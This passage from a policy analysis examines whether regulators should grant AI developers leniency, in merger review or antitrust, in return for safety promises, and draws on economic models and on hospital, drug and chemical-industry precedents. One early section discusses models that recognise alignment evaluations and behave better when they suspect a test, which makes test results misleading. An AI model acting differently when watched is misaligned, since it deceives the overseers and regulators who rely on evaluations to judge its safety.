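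Hart, Shleifer and Vishny found that private contractors are a better choice when competition or the contract can control cost-cutting that lowers quality. Business customers may notice a chatbot that gives bad advice and move to another provider. They are much less likely to notice that nobody reviews weekend alerts about weapons research until Monday, and most of the possible victims are not customers.

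If a developer finds a cheaper way to keep a safety promise, the public may get less safety. This is less of a problem with the cost savings that companies promise in merger cases, because a merged company that finds a cheaper way to achieve a promised saving saves even more.

### Why AI safety is hard to see

A company's accounts can show within a year whether its running costs have fallen, but the benefit of a safety measure may be an accident that does not happen. Suppose a measure cuts the annual chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through five years without a serious accident is then 95% with the measure and 90% without it. A regulator that initially gave even odds that the developer had taken the measure would be only 51% sure of it after five years without a serious accident, and would need about 290 such years to be 95% sure.

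Regulators therefore have to rely on tests, but models may recognise when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an evaluation of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

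A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any better as a result, but if it does, the test results could be very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it does not. If it suspects 96% of tests, the tests will show misbehaviour in just under 2% of cases. If it suspects a test in 10% of its real work, it will misbehave there about 18% of the time. A developer could honestly report the test result, and a regulator that repeated the tests would confirm it.

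Even inspectors with more access than the public can find it hard to reach a firm conclusion. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

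A regulator that gave Anthropic credit for the low risk would largely have been rewarding it for having weak models, and that protection disappears as the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic showed METR examples withheld from the published report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that had read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view. Access to the withheld examples let an outsider correct that view, which is more than most merger authorities can expect from a company's own consultants, but such access depends on the developer's willingness to share.

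### Measures that outsiders can check

Some safety measures are much easier to verify than others. An inspector can read payroll records, check who has access to a model's files or hire a team to try to steal the files. The CMA gives more weight to documents a company produced in its ordinary business than to analysis it commissioned for the case, and a safety regulator could do the same. Budgets, board papers and records of computing use are harder to tailor to a regulator than a published safety report.

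| Promised measure | What an outsider can check | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting a model against theft | Access records, locks and hardware; a staged break-in | Attackers with better methods than the test team |
| Safety staff | Payroll and job descriptions | What the staff work on, and whether managers act on their findings |
| Computing power for safety research | Usage records | Whether the experiments were useful |
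| Monitoring of models in use | The share of activity covered; whether planted misconduct sets off an alert | Misconduct unlike the planted kind |
| Tests of a model's behaviour | Records of the tests; repeat runs | Behaviour when the model does not suspect a test |

Among safety measures, promised security is the closest to a promised cost saving in how easy it is to credit. An inspector can test it within weeks by staging a theft instead of waiting for a real one. The developer also keeps more of the benefit than it does with most safety measures, because it has a strong interest in protecting a model that was expensive to train. In the earlier example, it might bear $12 million of the $15 million in expected harm, so the $10 million system would pay for itself. But when a promise is easy to believe because the developer benefits from keeping it, the developer would probably have taken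 the measure without credit.

Staffing is easy to count but less directly tied to the result. A developer could fill the promised posts by moving people from other safety work, or give the staff little computing power, without changing the count. The count does not show how many people would have been hired without credit either, but the developer's earlier budgets might show how many it had planned to hire before anyone discussed credit.

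Regulators could therefore base credit for these measures on evidence, provided the credit is too small to draw people away from work that nobody can count. That shift matters most at developers where a few experienced researchers do both kinds of work. A developer can usually hire guards and security engineers without taking anyone off the search for unlisted dangers.

### Could a merger of AI labs earn credit for safety?

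Suppose two leading AI developers wanted to merge and argued that the merged company would be safer. It might pool their safety researchers, use the better of their two security systems for every model, and have one fewer rival to race against.

The first two benefits would face the baseline test, in which the CMA asks whether companies could realistically get a benefit by hiring staff, investing more or licensing each other's technology. Two developers could share many safety methods by agreement while staying separate, and either could improve its security by spending more. They would have to show that they had tried these routes and failed, or that the routes were impractical.

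The claim that a merger would slow the race is more interesting, because a merger changes the race directly. If two of the three developers in Gan's race model merged, the new company would take into account two-thirds of the danger it adds by moving faster, instead of one-third, but it could still lose the prize to the third developer. A merger of all three would have a much larger effect, because its owners would bear all of the companies' losses from a catastrophe and have no rival. That is close to the position that Gan's common rule on speed creates.

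Tsoy's model doesn't support the developers' claim that a merger would improve safety, because it has no race for a merger to slow. The reasoning in its appendix implies that providers that merge would raise fees without adding safety. The claim would therefore be strongest for dangers that come from haste and weakest for everyday errors, where losing a competitor could reduce the pressure to keep customers satisfied.

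Even if Gan's account is right, merger law would probably not credit the safety benefit. The merged company would be safer because it released new models later, and in ordinary merger cases slower product improvement is part of the harm. DOJ and FTC don't accept benefits that come from an anticompetitive reduction in output. They also count only benefits in the market where competition suffers, following the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in United States v. Philadelphia National Bank. A lower chance of catastrophe mostly helps people who buy nothing from the merged company.

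British law is somewhat broader. The CMA can consider benefits to customers in any UK market, including higher quality. A chatbot that gives less dangerous advice might count as better quality for its users, but protection for bystanders is harder to fit into that definition. Australia has gone further. In 2023 its competition authority approved the purchase of Origin Energy by Brookfield and MidOcean, subject to remedies, because it expected the deal to speed up the building of renewable power and cut greenhouse gas emissions sooner. Lower emissions benefit everyone, as a lower risk of an AI catastrophe would, but they are easier to assess because an authority can count wind farms and estimate the emissions they avoid.

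The baseline test also applies to the slower race. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed would bring the same benefit without leaving customers with a single supplier. The merging developers could reply that governments have not adopted such a rule and that a voluntary agreement would break down, as it does in the model. The CMA considers only realistic alternatives, so the developers' claim would be stronger if governments were less willing to regulate.

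The companies' own gains are another reason for caution. In Lagerlöf and Heidhues's example, demanding proof is better than blocking every merger only if the companies gain less than twice as much as society does from a good merger. Beyond that point, they spend more on producing evidence than it is worth to the public. Two leading AI developers could expect very large profits from merging, so they might spend heavily on the safety case even if the public benefits were modest.

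An authority that wanted to approve the merger anyway could make parts of the promise binding, as the CMA did with Vodafone and Three. It could require the better security system at every site by a certain date and send in a team to test it. Requiring the company not to rush would be much harder, because the authority would have to decide how long each new model should take, and after the merger it would have fewer rival developers, or none, to compare the company with.

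## Would exempting joint safety agreements from competition law help?

AI developers could cooperate on safety without merging, by agreeing to share research, test each other's models or slow down together. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so some lawyers and AI companies want an exemption for agreements that improve safety. Such an exemption would be a form of regulatory leniency, because the authorities would tolerate less competition in return for promised safety.

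### What US law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between rivals under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering any justification.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty about the law deters useful cooperation even where a court would probably allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, for instance, but only models already on sale, and Felstead suspects that fear of the regulators was one reason. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests four remedies:

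- Congress could widen a law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It guarantees qualifying ventures the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount. It doesn't cover agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow, temporary and reviewable exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk.
- Congress could copy a 2015 cybersecurity law that lets companies exchange information about threats without breaching competition law.
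- The DOJ and FTC could reissue their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with a safe harbour for AI safety research.
- Laboratories could ask the DOJ for a "business review", in which it gives its opinion of a specific plan.

A joint pause is the hardest safety agreement to defend under competition law. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for defectors, are also evidence of an agreement to limit output. The scheme would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, but one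 firm's failed test would still halt another firm's work.

Courts might not accept safety as a defense either. When an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A statute requiring the pause would remove most of the problem, because companies obeying a law are not conspiring.

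### What the labs have asked for

The guidelines that Felstead wants back date from 2000. Under their "safety zone", the DOJ and FTC would not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened a consultation on new ones in February 2026. Several submissions asked for AI safety work to be protected. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported that comments had closed in May without any replacement, and that one think tank had proposed a 25% threshold for joint research. Neither threshold would help the leading developers much, because together they probably hold far more of the market.

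In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a limited exemption so that AI companies could work together on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had gone further, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, said at the time that no laboratory had requested a meeting with his office. That week, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

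Competition officials were sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

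Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, who had already begun to sue. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

Most of this argument is about prices, entry barriers and legal certainty. Whether cooperating on safety would lead companies to do more of it is a separate question, which economists have studied most closely for environmental agreements.

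### Why agreeing to invest can reduce investment

Some European competition authorities have considered letting rivals agree to make greener products. Schinkel and Spiegel (2016), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, asked whether firms would invest more in sustainability under such agreements than when competing. In their model, firms invest only because customers will pay more for a greener product. Two firms first choose how much to invest, then how much to produce.

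Suppose the products are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and customers would pay up to 10 above the production cost for the first unit of either. Each unit of investment raises that amount by 1. If firm 1 invests v₁ and sells q₁, its profit is

(10 + v₁ − q₁ − ½q₂) × q₁ − v₁²/2.

The firms can compete on both investment and output, or agree on investment, on output or on both. Schinkel and Spiegel's formulas give the following results for these cases. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

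| What the firms agree on | Investment per firm | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Customers' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 73 |
| Investment only | 4.7 | 5.9 | 23.5 | 52 |
| Output only | 10.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 67 |
| Both | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 38 |

Firms that agree only on investment invest the least. When a competing firm adds a unit of investment, its own sales rise by 0.53 and its rival's fall by 0.13, so a quarter of its gain comes out of its rival's profit. Firms that choose investment together take that loss into account, so both invest less than they would if each chose separately. Their products become less attractive and sales fall, which makes investing even less worthwhile. Profits still rise, so the firms would have reason to sign such an agreement.

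An agreement on output has the opposite effect on investment. Firms that set output together to maximize their combined profit assign more of it to the firm with the more attractive product. An extra unit of investment now raises a firm's sales by 0.67 and cuts its rival's by 0.33, and the firm earns 10 above production cost on each sale instead of 7. The firms can no longer compete by producing more, so they compete harder through investment.

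Authorities usually go against this ranking, tolerating joint environmental standards more readily than limits on output. But the result is a weak argument for output agreements. *Production agreements, sustainability investments, and consumer welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022) extends the model to investments that also change production costs, and compares what customers and firms gain. In its example, the comparison depends on how expensive investment is.

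| Cost of investing, compared with the first table | Investment without and with an output agreement | Customers' gain without and with | Profit per firm without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% lower | 11.4 and 16.7 | 110 and 119 | 21.2 and 7.4 |
| The same | 7.4 and 10.0 | 73 and 67 | 21.0 and 16.7 |
| Three times as high | 1.7 and 2.0 | 33 and 24 | 17.6 and 18.0 |

Output agreements benefit customers only when investment is cheap, but then the firms spend so much trying to outdo each other that the agreement lowers their profits. Schinkel and colleagues show that this holds throughout their model, so firms will not voluntarily form an output agreement that benefits customers. According to a companion paper, output agreements always harm customers when there are more than two firms.

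### When one firm's investment helps its rivals

Defenders of green agreements, including the competition lawyer Maurits Dolmans and the economics consultancy Oxera, reply that cooperation can raise investment when one firm's investment benefits the others. For instance, a firm that cleans up its factories may improve the whole industry's reputation, which helps its rivals even if they invest nothing. Each firm then invests too little on its own, and an agreement can correct this.

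Schinkel and Spiegel's own model allows for such cases when they add a spillover, the amount that a unit of one firm's investment adds to what customers will pay for the other firm's product. An agreement on investment then raises investment if the spillover is more than half the substitutability, or more than 0.25 in the example.

| Spillover | Investment with no agreement | Investment when firms agree on it |
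| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 8.3 | 12.0 |

At a spillover of 0.4, extra investment by one firm raises the other's sales instead of lowering them. So an agreement on how much to invest increases investment if one firm's extra investment benefits its rivals overall, and reduces it if the extra investment mainly takes their customers.

Schinkel and his coauthors accept this exception but caution against relying on it. EU law requires that customers be no worse off, and Schinkel and colleagues conclude that voluntary agreements cannot be relied on to both meet that requirement and advance sustainability. Schinkel and Spiegel cite Schinkel and Toth's finding that private contributions to a public good fall when a cartel provides it. In practice, every industry that wants an exemption also has a reason to claim that its spillovers are large.

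The two sides therefore disagree more about how common large spillovers are than about the theory. In AI safety, whether spillovers are large depends on the kind of work.

### Which case does AI safety resemble?

Some safety features help a developer win customers. A business choosing a chatbot may prefer one that gives fewer dangerous answers, leaks less data or resists users' attempts to manipulate it. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model have the same motive to invest in safety. If developers agreed on how much to spend on these features, that motive would be weaker.

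By contrast, research that prevents an industry-wide disaster also benefits rivals. If one developer finds and publishes a reliable way to detect a model that is hiding its aims, its rivals become safer too, and all of them avoid a public backlash.

Suppose there are three developers, and a safety effort of s costs s²/2, as in the earlier examples. The table shows how much effort each developer would choose on its own, and how much they would agree on to maximise their joint profit.

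| What one more unit of a developer's effort does | Effort alone | Effort agreed jointly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saves it 2 and takes 3 from rivals | 5 | 2 |
| Saves each of the three developers 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Saves each of the three 2 and takes 3 from rivals | 5 | 6 |
| Saves each of the three 2 and takes 5 from rivals | 7 | 6 |

The last two rows are probably the most realistic, since much safety research both protects the industry and attracts customers. In these cases, a modest change in how much business developers gain from safety determines whether an agreement raises or lowers effort. Even when developers agree on an effort of 6, they count only the harm to themselves, so that effort could be well below what the public needs.

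Developers could also share results without agreeing on how much to spend. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, a larger spillover raises investment even if the firms still choose it separately, from 7.4 to 8.3 in the example. That result depends on investment always making a product more attractive. A developer that wants only a certain level of protection might cut its own research when a rival publishes something useful, in which case sharing would save money without improving safety. Tsoy's agencies cut back in this way when the provider supplied more safety data.

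### Would rival labs slow down without an exemption?

Delay is also part of a developer's safety effort, and in this case the effect found for green agreements can benefit the public. Developers race to build more capable models partly to take customers from each other. An agreement that removes that motive should lower spending on capabilities, which is the purpose of a pause.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published five days before the White House accord, examines whether developers need an agreement to slow down. It models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than full-speed development. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own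 progress and falls with its rival's.

Suppose that developing AI at full speed raises a firm's profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no risk of disaster. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge, Fudenberg and Koh's conditions give three outcomes.

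| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | Both firms race, and a joint slowdown does not last |
| 5% to 15% | Racing and slowing down can each last, depending on what the firms expect of each other |
| Above 15% | A joint slowdown can last, and racing regardless of the rival no longer makes sense |

The lower limit is the 5 points of yearly growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. The upper limit is higher because a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 30%, or 15 points. Between the two limits, a slowdown holds because each firm expects that if it starts racing again, its rival will too. But in Gan's race for a single prize, voluntary slowdowns broke down.

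Permission to talk would matter most in the middle range, where two firms could be stuck in a race that both would rather leave. Below 5%, they earn more by racing even allowing for the disaster, so they would have no use for an exemption. The public might still want them to slow down, because the model includes only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to others into account.

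Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before its rivals learn of it. Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a fixed time before release, which gives a firm that cheats a longer lead. In the example, a slowdown can last only if firms release models within about a year of building them when the yearly risk is 6%, or within about six months when it is 5.5%. Secrecy also makes mutual racing a possible outcome at every level of risk.

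Information about rivals' unreleased models would therefore make a slowdown easier to sustain, but competition lawyers worry most about this kind of exchange. Mondaq's note on safety collaboration treats talks about capabilities, training investment and release dates as legally riskier than reports of technical threats. If an outside evaluator collected the information and reported only whether each developer was keeping to its limit, developers could be assured that their rivals were complying without seeing each other's plans.

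Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and a third could undo their slowdown. Schinkel and Spiegel describe a similar problem in the Netherlands, where energy companies agreed to close five coal plants with about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The competition authority objected partly because other polluters would buy the emission allowances that the plants no longer needed. Developers that stayed out of a pause could win customers from those that joined, and perhaps hire their researchers. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so their results apply to delay but not to safety spending.

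Anthropic has slowed down without an exemption. In November 2026, it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, after similar delays at OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Rivals may be sustaining the slowdown by watching each other, but each company may instead be acting on its own worries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called for legislation, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

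### Which agreements put effort at risk

The agreements that competition law treats most harshly are not the ones most likely to reduce safety effort.

| What developers agree on | Likely effect on their own effort | Legal risk in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanging reports of threats, incidents and flaws | Small risk of relying on others' work | Low |
| Pooling research on shared disasters | Higher if the benefits spill over to rivals; lower if the pool replaces their own research | Moderate |
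| A common level of safety that customers notice | Lower, because it removes a way to win customers | Moderate; courts usually apply the rule of reason |
| A joint pause | More delay; effect on safety spending unknown | High |

The agreements most likely to reduce safety effort are those that fix how much each developer does on safety features that customers can compare. Such an agreement can look responsible, and the developers would profit from it even if customers never got a safer product. A shared minimum is less risky because a developer can still win business by exceeding it. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop making their least efficient models, after finding that they would still compete on price, washing performance and brand image. But if customers cannot tell which developers exceed a minimum, few developers will have a commercial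 reason to do so.

The strongest economic case for an exemption is for pooling research on shared disasters, provided that each developer keeps its own safety budget. Felstead's proposal to widen the research law would cover such ventures, but its wording would need to distinguish a joint laboratory from an agreement that caps what each member spends elsewhere, because developers could describe both as safety research.

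## What happened when other regulators gave credit for promises?

Regulators in other industries have traded leniency for promises for decades. American states have let rival hospitals merge in return for commitments on price and quality, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell some medicines before they finish the decisive trials. Chemical companies wrote their own environmental code, and bank supervisors let banks estimate their own risks. Researchers studying these cases usually measured prices, pollution, late trials or loan defaults rather than effort, and only some could compare companies that got credit with similar companies that did not.

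### Hospitals that merged on a promise

A US state can shield a hospital merger from federal competition law by issuing a certificate of public advantage. State officials must find that the merger's likely benefits outweigh the lost competition, then supervise the merged hospitals for as long as the certificate lasts. The hospitals usually promise to limit prices, keep up quality and share their savings with the public.

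The FTC (2022) counted ten of these certificates, seven of them for mergers between an area's only two general hospitals. FTC staff wrote the paper to persuade state legislators not to issue more, so it is not a neutral source. But the price studies it relies on compare the merged hospitals with similar ones elsewhere.

| Hospital | Promise | Prices under the certificate | Prices after it ended |
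| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission Health, North Carolina (1995–2016) | Caps on profit margins and costs | Rose at least 20% more than at similar hospitals up to 2008 | Rose by a further 38% |
| Benefis, Montana (1996–2009) | A cap on revenue | Kept pace with similar hospitals | Rose at least 20% |
| Southern Maine Medical Center (2009–2015) | A limit on its profit margin | Rose 8% to 13% more, which could be chance | Rose almost 50% |
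| Maine Medical Center, which has the same owner | None | Rose 38% | 62% higher than before the merger |

Benefis and Southern Maine broadly kept to their limits until the certificates ended. Mission's prices rose despite its caps, perhaps because the state limited margins and costs rather than prices. In Maine, the owner raised prices at the hospital the certificate did not cover, much as the worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model neglects the task that nobody measures. Prices at a fifth hospital system, Palmetto in South Carolina, rose no faster than elsewhere, but Palmetto still had competitors, so the certificate may have done little to restrain them.

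These studies provide more evidence about price than about quality of care. Quality at Southern Maine fell on most measures after its certificate expired. FTC staff knew of no study showing that hospitals had achieved the benefits they claimed for their mergers, although few researchers had looked.

Several states also ended or weakened supervision while the mergers stayed in place. Montana's legislature ended the Benefis certificate at the hospital's urging and over the attorney general's objections, and North Carolina repealed its law after Mission lobbied for it to do so. West Virginia approved a merger in 2016, and soon afterwards halved the supervising agency's budget and abolished the salaried board that had approved the merger.

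#### Ballad Health's promises

Ballad Health formed in January 2018, when the two main hospital systems in north-east Tennessee and south-west Virginia merged. It runs 20 hospitals. In return for the merger, it accepted limits on price increases and made commitments on quality and charity care. It also promised to spend $308 million over ten years on needs such as mental health, children's services and rural care.

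Both states appointed monitors. Virginia checks 49 conditions every year, while Tennessee designed a score covering the region's health, access to care, quality and Ballad's economic conduct.

Kelman (2024) found that Tennessee gave Ballad full marks on dozens of quality measures as long as it reported a value, good or bad. Only 5% of the final score depended on how well the hospitals performed. Ballad consistently missed its quality targets, but it still received A grades and the state's annual approval, and it paid no penalty.

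Tennessee revised the terms from January 2025, raising the weight of quality in the score from 20% to 40%. It did not calculate a score for the year to June 2025, to give Ballad time to collect the new data. The state made a written assessment of that year instead and found that the merger still benefited the public, according to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026).

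#### How Ballad's quality changed

The *Certificate Of Public Advantage Monitor Annual Report* (2026) shows that Ballad did better on 10 of 18 target measures than in 2017, the last year before the merger, and worse on seven. The remaining measure was new. A year earlier, the Tennessee Department of Health had reported improvement on 9 of 17 measures.

The rate of pressure ulcers fell by more than 80%. But the share of patients willing to recommend their hospital also fell, from 73.7% to 60.5%, and patients rated communication with nurses and doctors lower than before the merger. In a separate survey by Joe Landsman, Tennessee's monitor, 36 of 40 patients said they would recommend Ballad, but he had sent it to about 300 people and most did not reply.

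A comparison with 2017 cannot isolate the merger's effect, because the pandemic also disrupted hospitals everywhere. Landsman notes that most American hospitals have since returned to their earlier quality, which makes Ballad's seven shortfalls harder to blame on the pandemic.

In the Tennessee counties that Ballad serves, the share of mothers who smoked during pregnancy fell from about 25% in 2014 to 8.9% in 2024. The health department calls such gains meaningful progress towards Ballad's goals. But the share fell by almost exactly the same proportion in similar counties that Ballad does not serve, from 22.6% to 8.0%, so there is no sign in these figures that anything Ballad spent on the problem made a difference.

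#### How the states checked the money

The spending promise had the best safeguards. The states first calculated the two hospital systems' average spending in each area over the three years before the merger. Only spending above that average counts towards Ballad's promise (Virginia Department of Health, *Virginia State Health Commissioner's Annual Decision Regarding the Ballad Health Cooperative Agreement*, 2026). Otherwise Ballad could cut an old programme and present its replacement as new.

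In the year to June 2025, Ballad had to spend a baseline of $74.4 million on rural care, plus the $3 million it had promised. It spent $76.4 million on the baseline, and another $9.7 million counted towards the promise. It met the year's target in all six areas, but was still $4.1 million behind on mental health over the life of the agreement.

The monitors also stopped Ballad from counting spending that the states had not approved. After the year ended, Ballad asked to include extra overhead in its mental health total. Tennessee refused most of the request, and Landsman cut the total by about $918,000.

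A baseline of past spending is still only an estimate of what the hospitals would have done without the merger. Unless the states adjust it for inflation, it gets easier to meet every year, and Ballad could report meeting it while an old programme shrank considerably in real terms.

#### A promise that Ballad wrote itself

The terms also required Ballad to write its own three-year plan for buildings and equipment and to spend at least 90% of the planned amount. The plan called for $67.3 million in the year to June 2025. Ballad's buildings and equipment lost $124.5 million in value that year through age and wear (depreciation). So Ballad could have kept this promise by investing about half as much as these assets lost in value, not counting any projects it paid for under the $308 million commitment.

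Ballad invested an average of 77% of depreciation from 2019 to 2024, while large rural health systems averaged 103% from 2019 to 2023. This is the strongest evidence that the company's effort was low, because it concerns money spent and has a comparison group. It does not prove crowding out, because nobody has published the corresponding figures from before the merger, and merged systems may need fewer buildings.

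Landsman had raised the issue in earlier reports, and in the year to June 2025 Ballad's investment rose to 128% of depreciation. The monitoring may have helped, but Ballad also had more money to spend. Its operating income increased from $4.7 million to $29.7 million, partly because the state's health programme for poorer residents paid it more. Tennessee has since added capital spending to its score.

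Tennessee may now stop supervising Ballad. In the spring of 2026 the state's House of Representatives voted 79 to 14 for a bill to end the certificate in 2028, according to the Manchester Times' *House passes Ballad Health monopoly appeal, heeds some of the FTC's advice*. FTC officials had opposed the merger from the start, but they warned that ending supervision before any competitor had arrived would be "the worst possible outcome for patients" (FTC, 2026). The state had also dropped a condition that barred Ballad from opposing rivals' applications to open hospitals.

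A separate law will let new general hospitals open without the state's permission from July 2030, according to Mondaq's *2026 Legislative Recap* (2026). This could bring back competition, but more than twelve years after the merger. The FTC has been studying Ballad's effect on prices, quality and wages since 2019 and had not finished by April 2026.

### Drugs sold before the final trial

Since 1992 the FDA has given some drugs for serious diseases accelerated approval based on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that predicts a benefit to patients without proving it. The company can sell the drug, and in return it promises a further trial to confirm the benefit, with a planned completion date.

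Early approval can make it profitable for a company to delay the final trial. Suppose a drug would earn $300 million a year, and the trial has a 40% chance of showing that it doesn't work. Before approval, each year of delay costs the company $180 million on average, because it postpones a 60% chance of earning that money. After early approval, the company is already earning the money and would lose it if the trial showed that the drug doesn't work, so each year of delay is worth $120 million on average. Doctors and insurers may press for the result, and a good one could raise sales, but the company no longer needs it to stay in business.

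The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked into delays in confirmatory trials after the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021. When its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, came out in 2022, the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, and 104 of them still had unfinished trials. In 35 of those 104 cases (34%), a trial had passed its original completion date (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2022). Four were more than five years late, according to Craven (2022), in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*.

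The 34% covers only accelerated approvals with a trial still outstanding. Some trials for the other 174 may also have finished late, so the share of late trials over the programme's history could be higher or lower than 34%.

Delays also have causes other than lack of effort. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* mentions that the standard treatment for a disease may change during a trial, and that drugs may change owners. A trial comparing a new drug with an old treatment makes less sense once doctors have stopped using the old one. But Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied approvals from 2012 to 2021, concluded that companies "face few consequences for delays", as quoted by HCPLive.

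Congress changed the rules in a spending law at the end of 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, companies must report progress every six months, and the procedure for withdrawing an approval is clearer. RAPS reports that the same three researchers wanted to see whether these changes would be enough to reduce delays.

The law does less about the FDA's own willingness to grant credit. In 2025 the inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its reviewers or outside advisers, and in two cases it had relied on analyses the company had not originally planned. Two of the drugs have since left the market and the confirmatory trial for the third is late, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*.

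These figures show that companies were slow to keep their promises, but not whether they put less into testing than they would have without early approval. Early approval delays some testing, because a company would otherwise have to finish a convincing trial before selling the drug. But it may also lead companies to develop drugs that they would otherwise have abandoned without any trials.

### Chemical companies that wrote their own code

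In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American chemical industry association launched Responsible Care, a program whose members promised to follow environmental and safety codes. Regulators gave them nothing in return. The industry wanted to repair its reputation and could hope that legislators would see less need for new laws.

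Economists and sociologists disagreed about whether a shared code would gradually change what companies regarded as normal behaviour or let them benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested this by comparing members with chemical companies outside the programme. They found no sign that members cut their pollution faster, and some evidence that members cut it more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, which the programme lacked at the time.

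*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two reasons why self-regulation programmes struggle. Companies can let others pay to protect the industry's reputation, and those with poor records have the most to gain from a respectable label.

Companies with deeper problems may have been keener to join Responsible Care, in which case members might have improved more slowly even without it. This makes it harder to tell whether the programme reduced effort. The result is consistent with the promise crowding out companies' own effort, but it is stronger evidence that the promise added nothing.

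Members' emissions were nevertheless falling. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper, the Chronicle, that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A member could therefore truthfully report progress, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had not caused it.

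The association later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outside parties verify. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that a federal report gave his research with Lenox some credit for the programme's improvement. He also wrote that in successful programmes, campaign groups or the threat of government regulation discipline members, and someone impartial, often an outsider, checks whether members comply.

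### Companies that report their own violations

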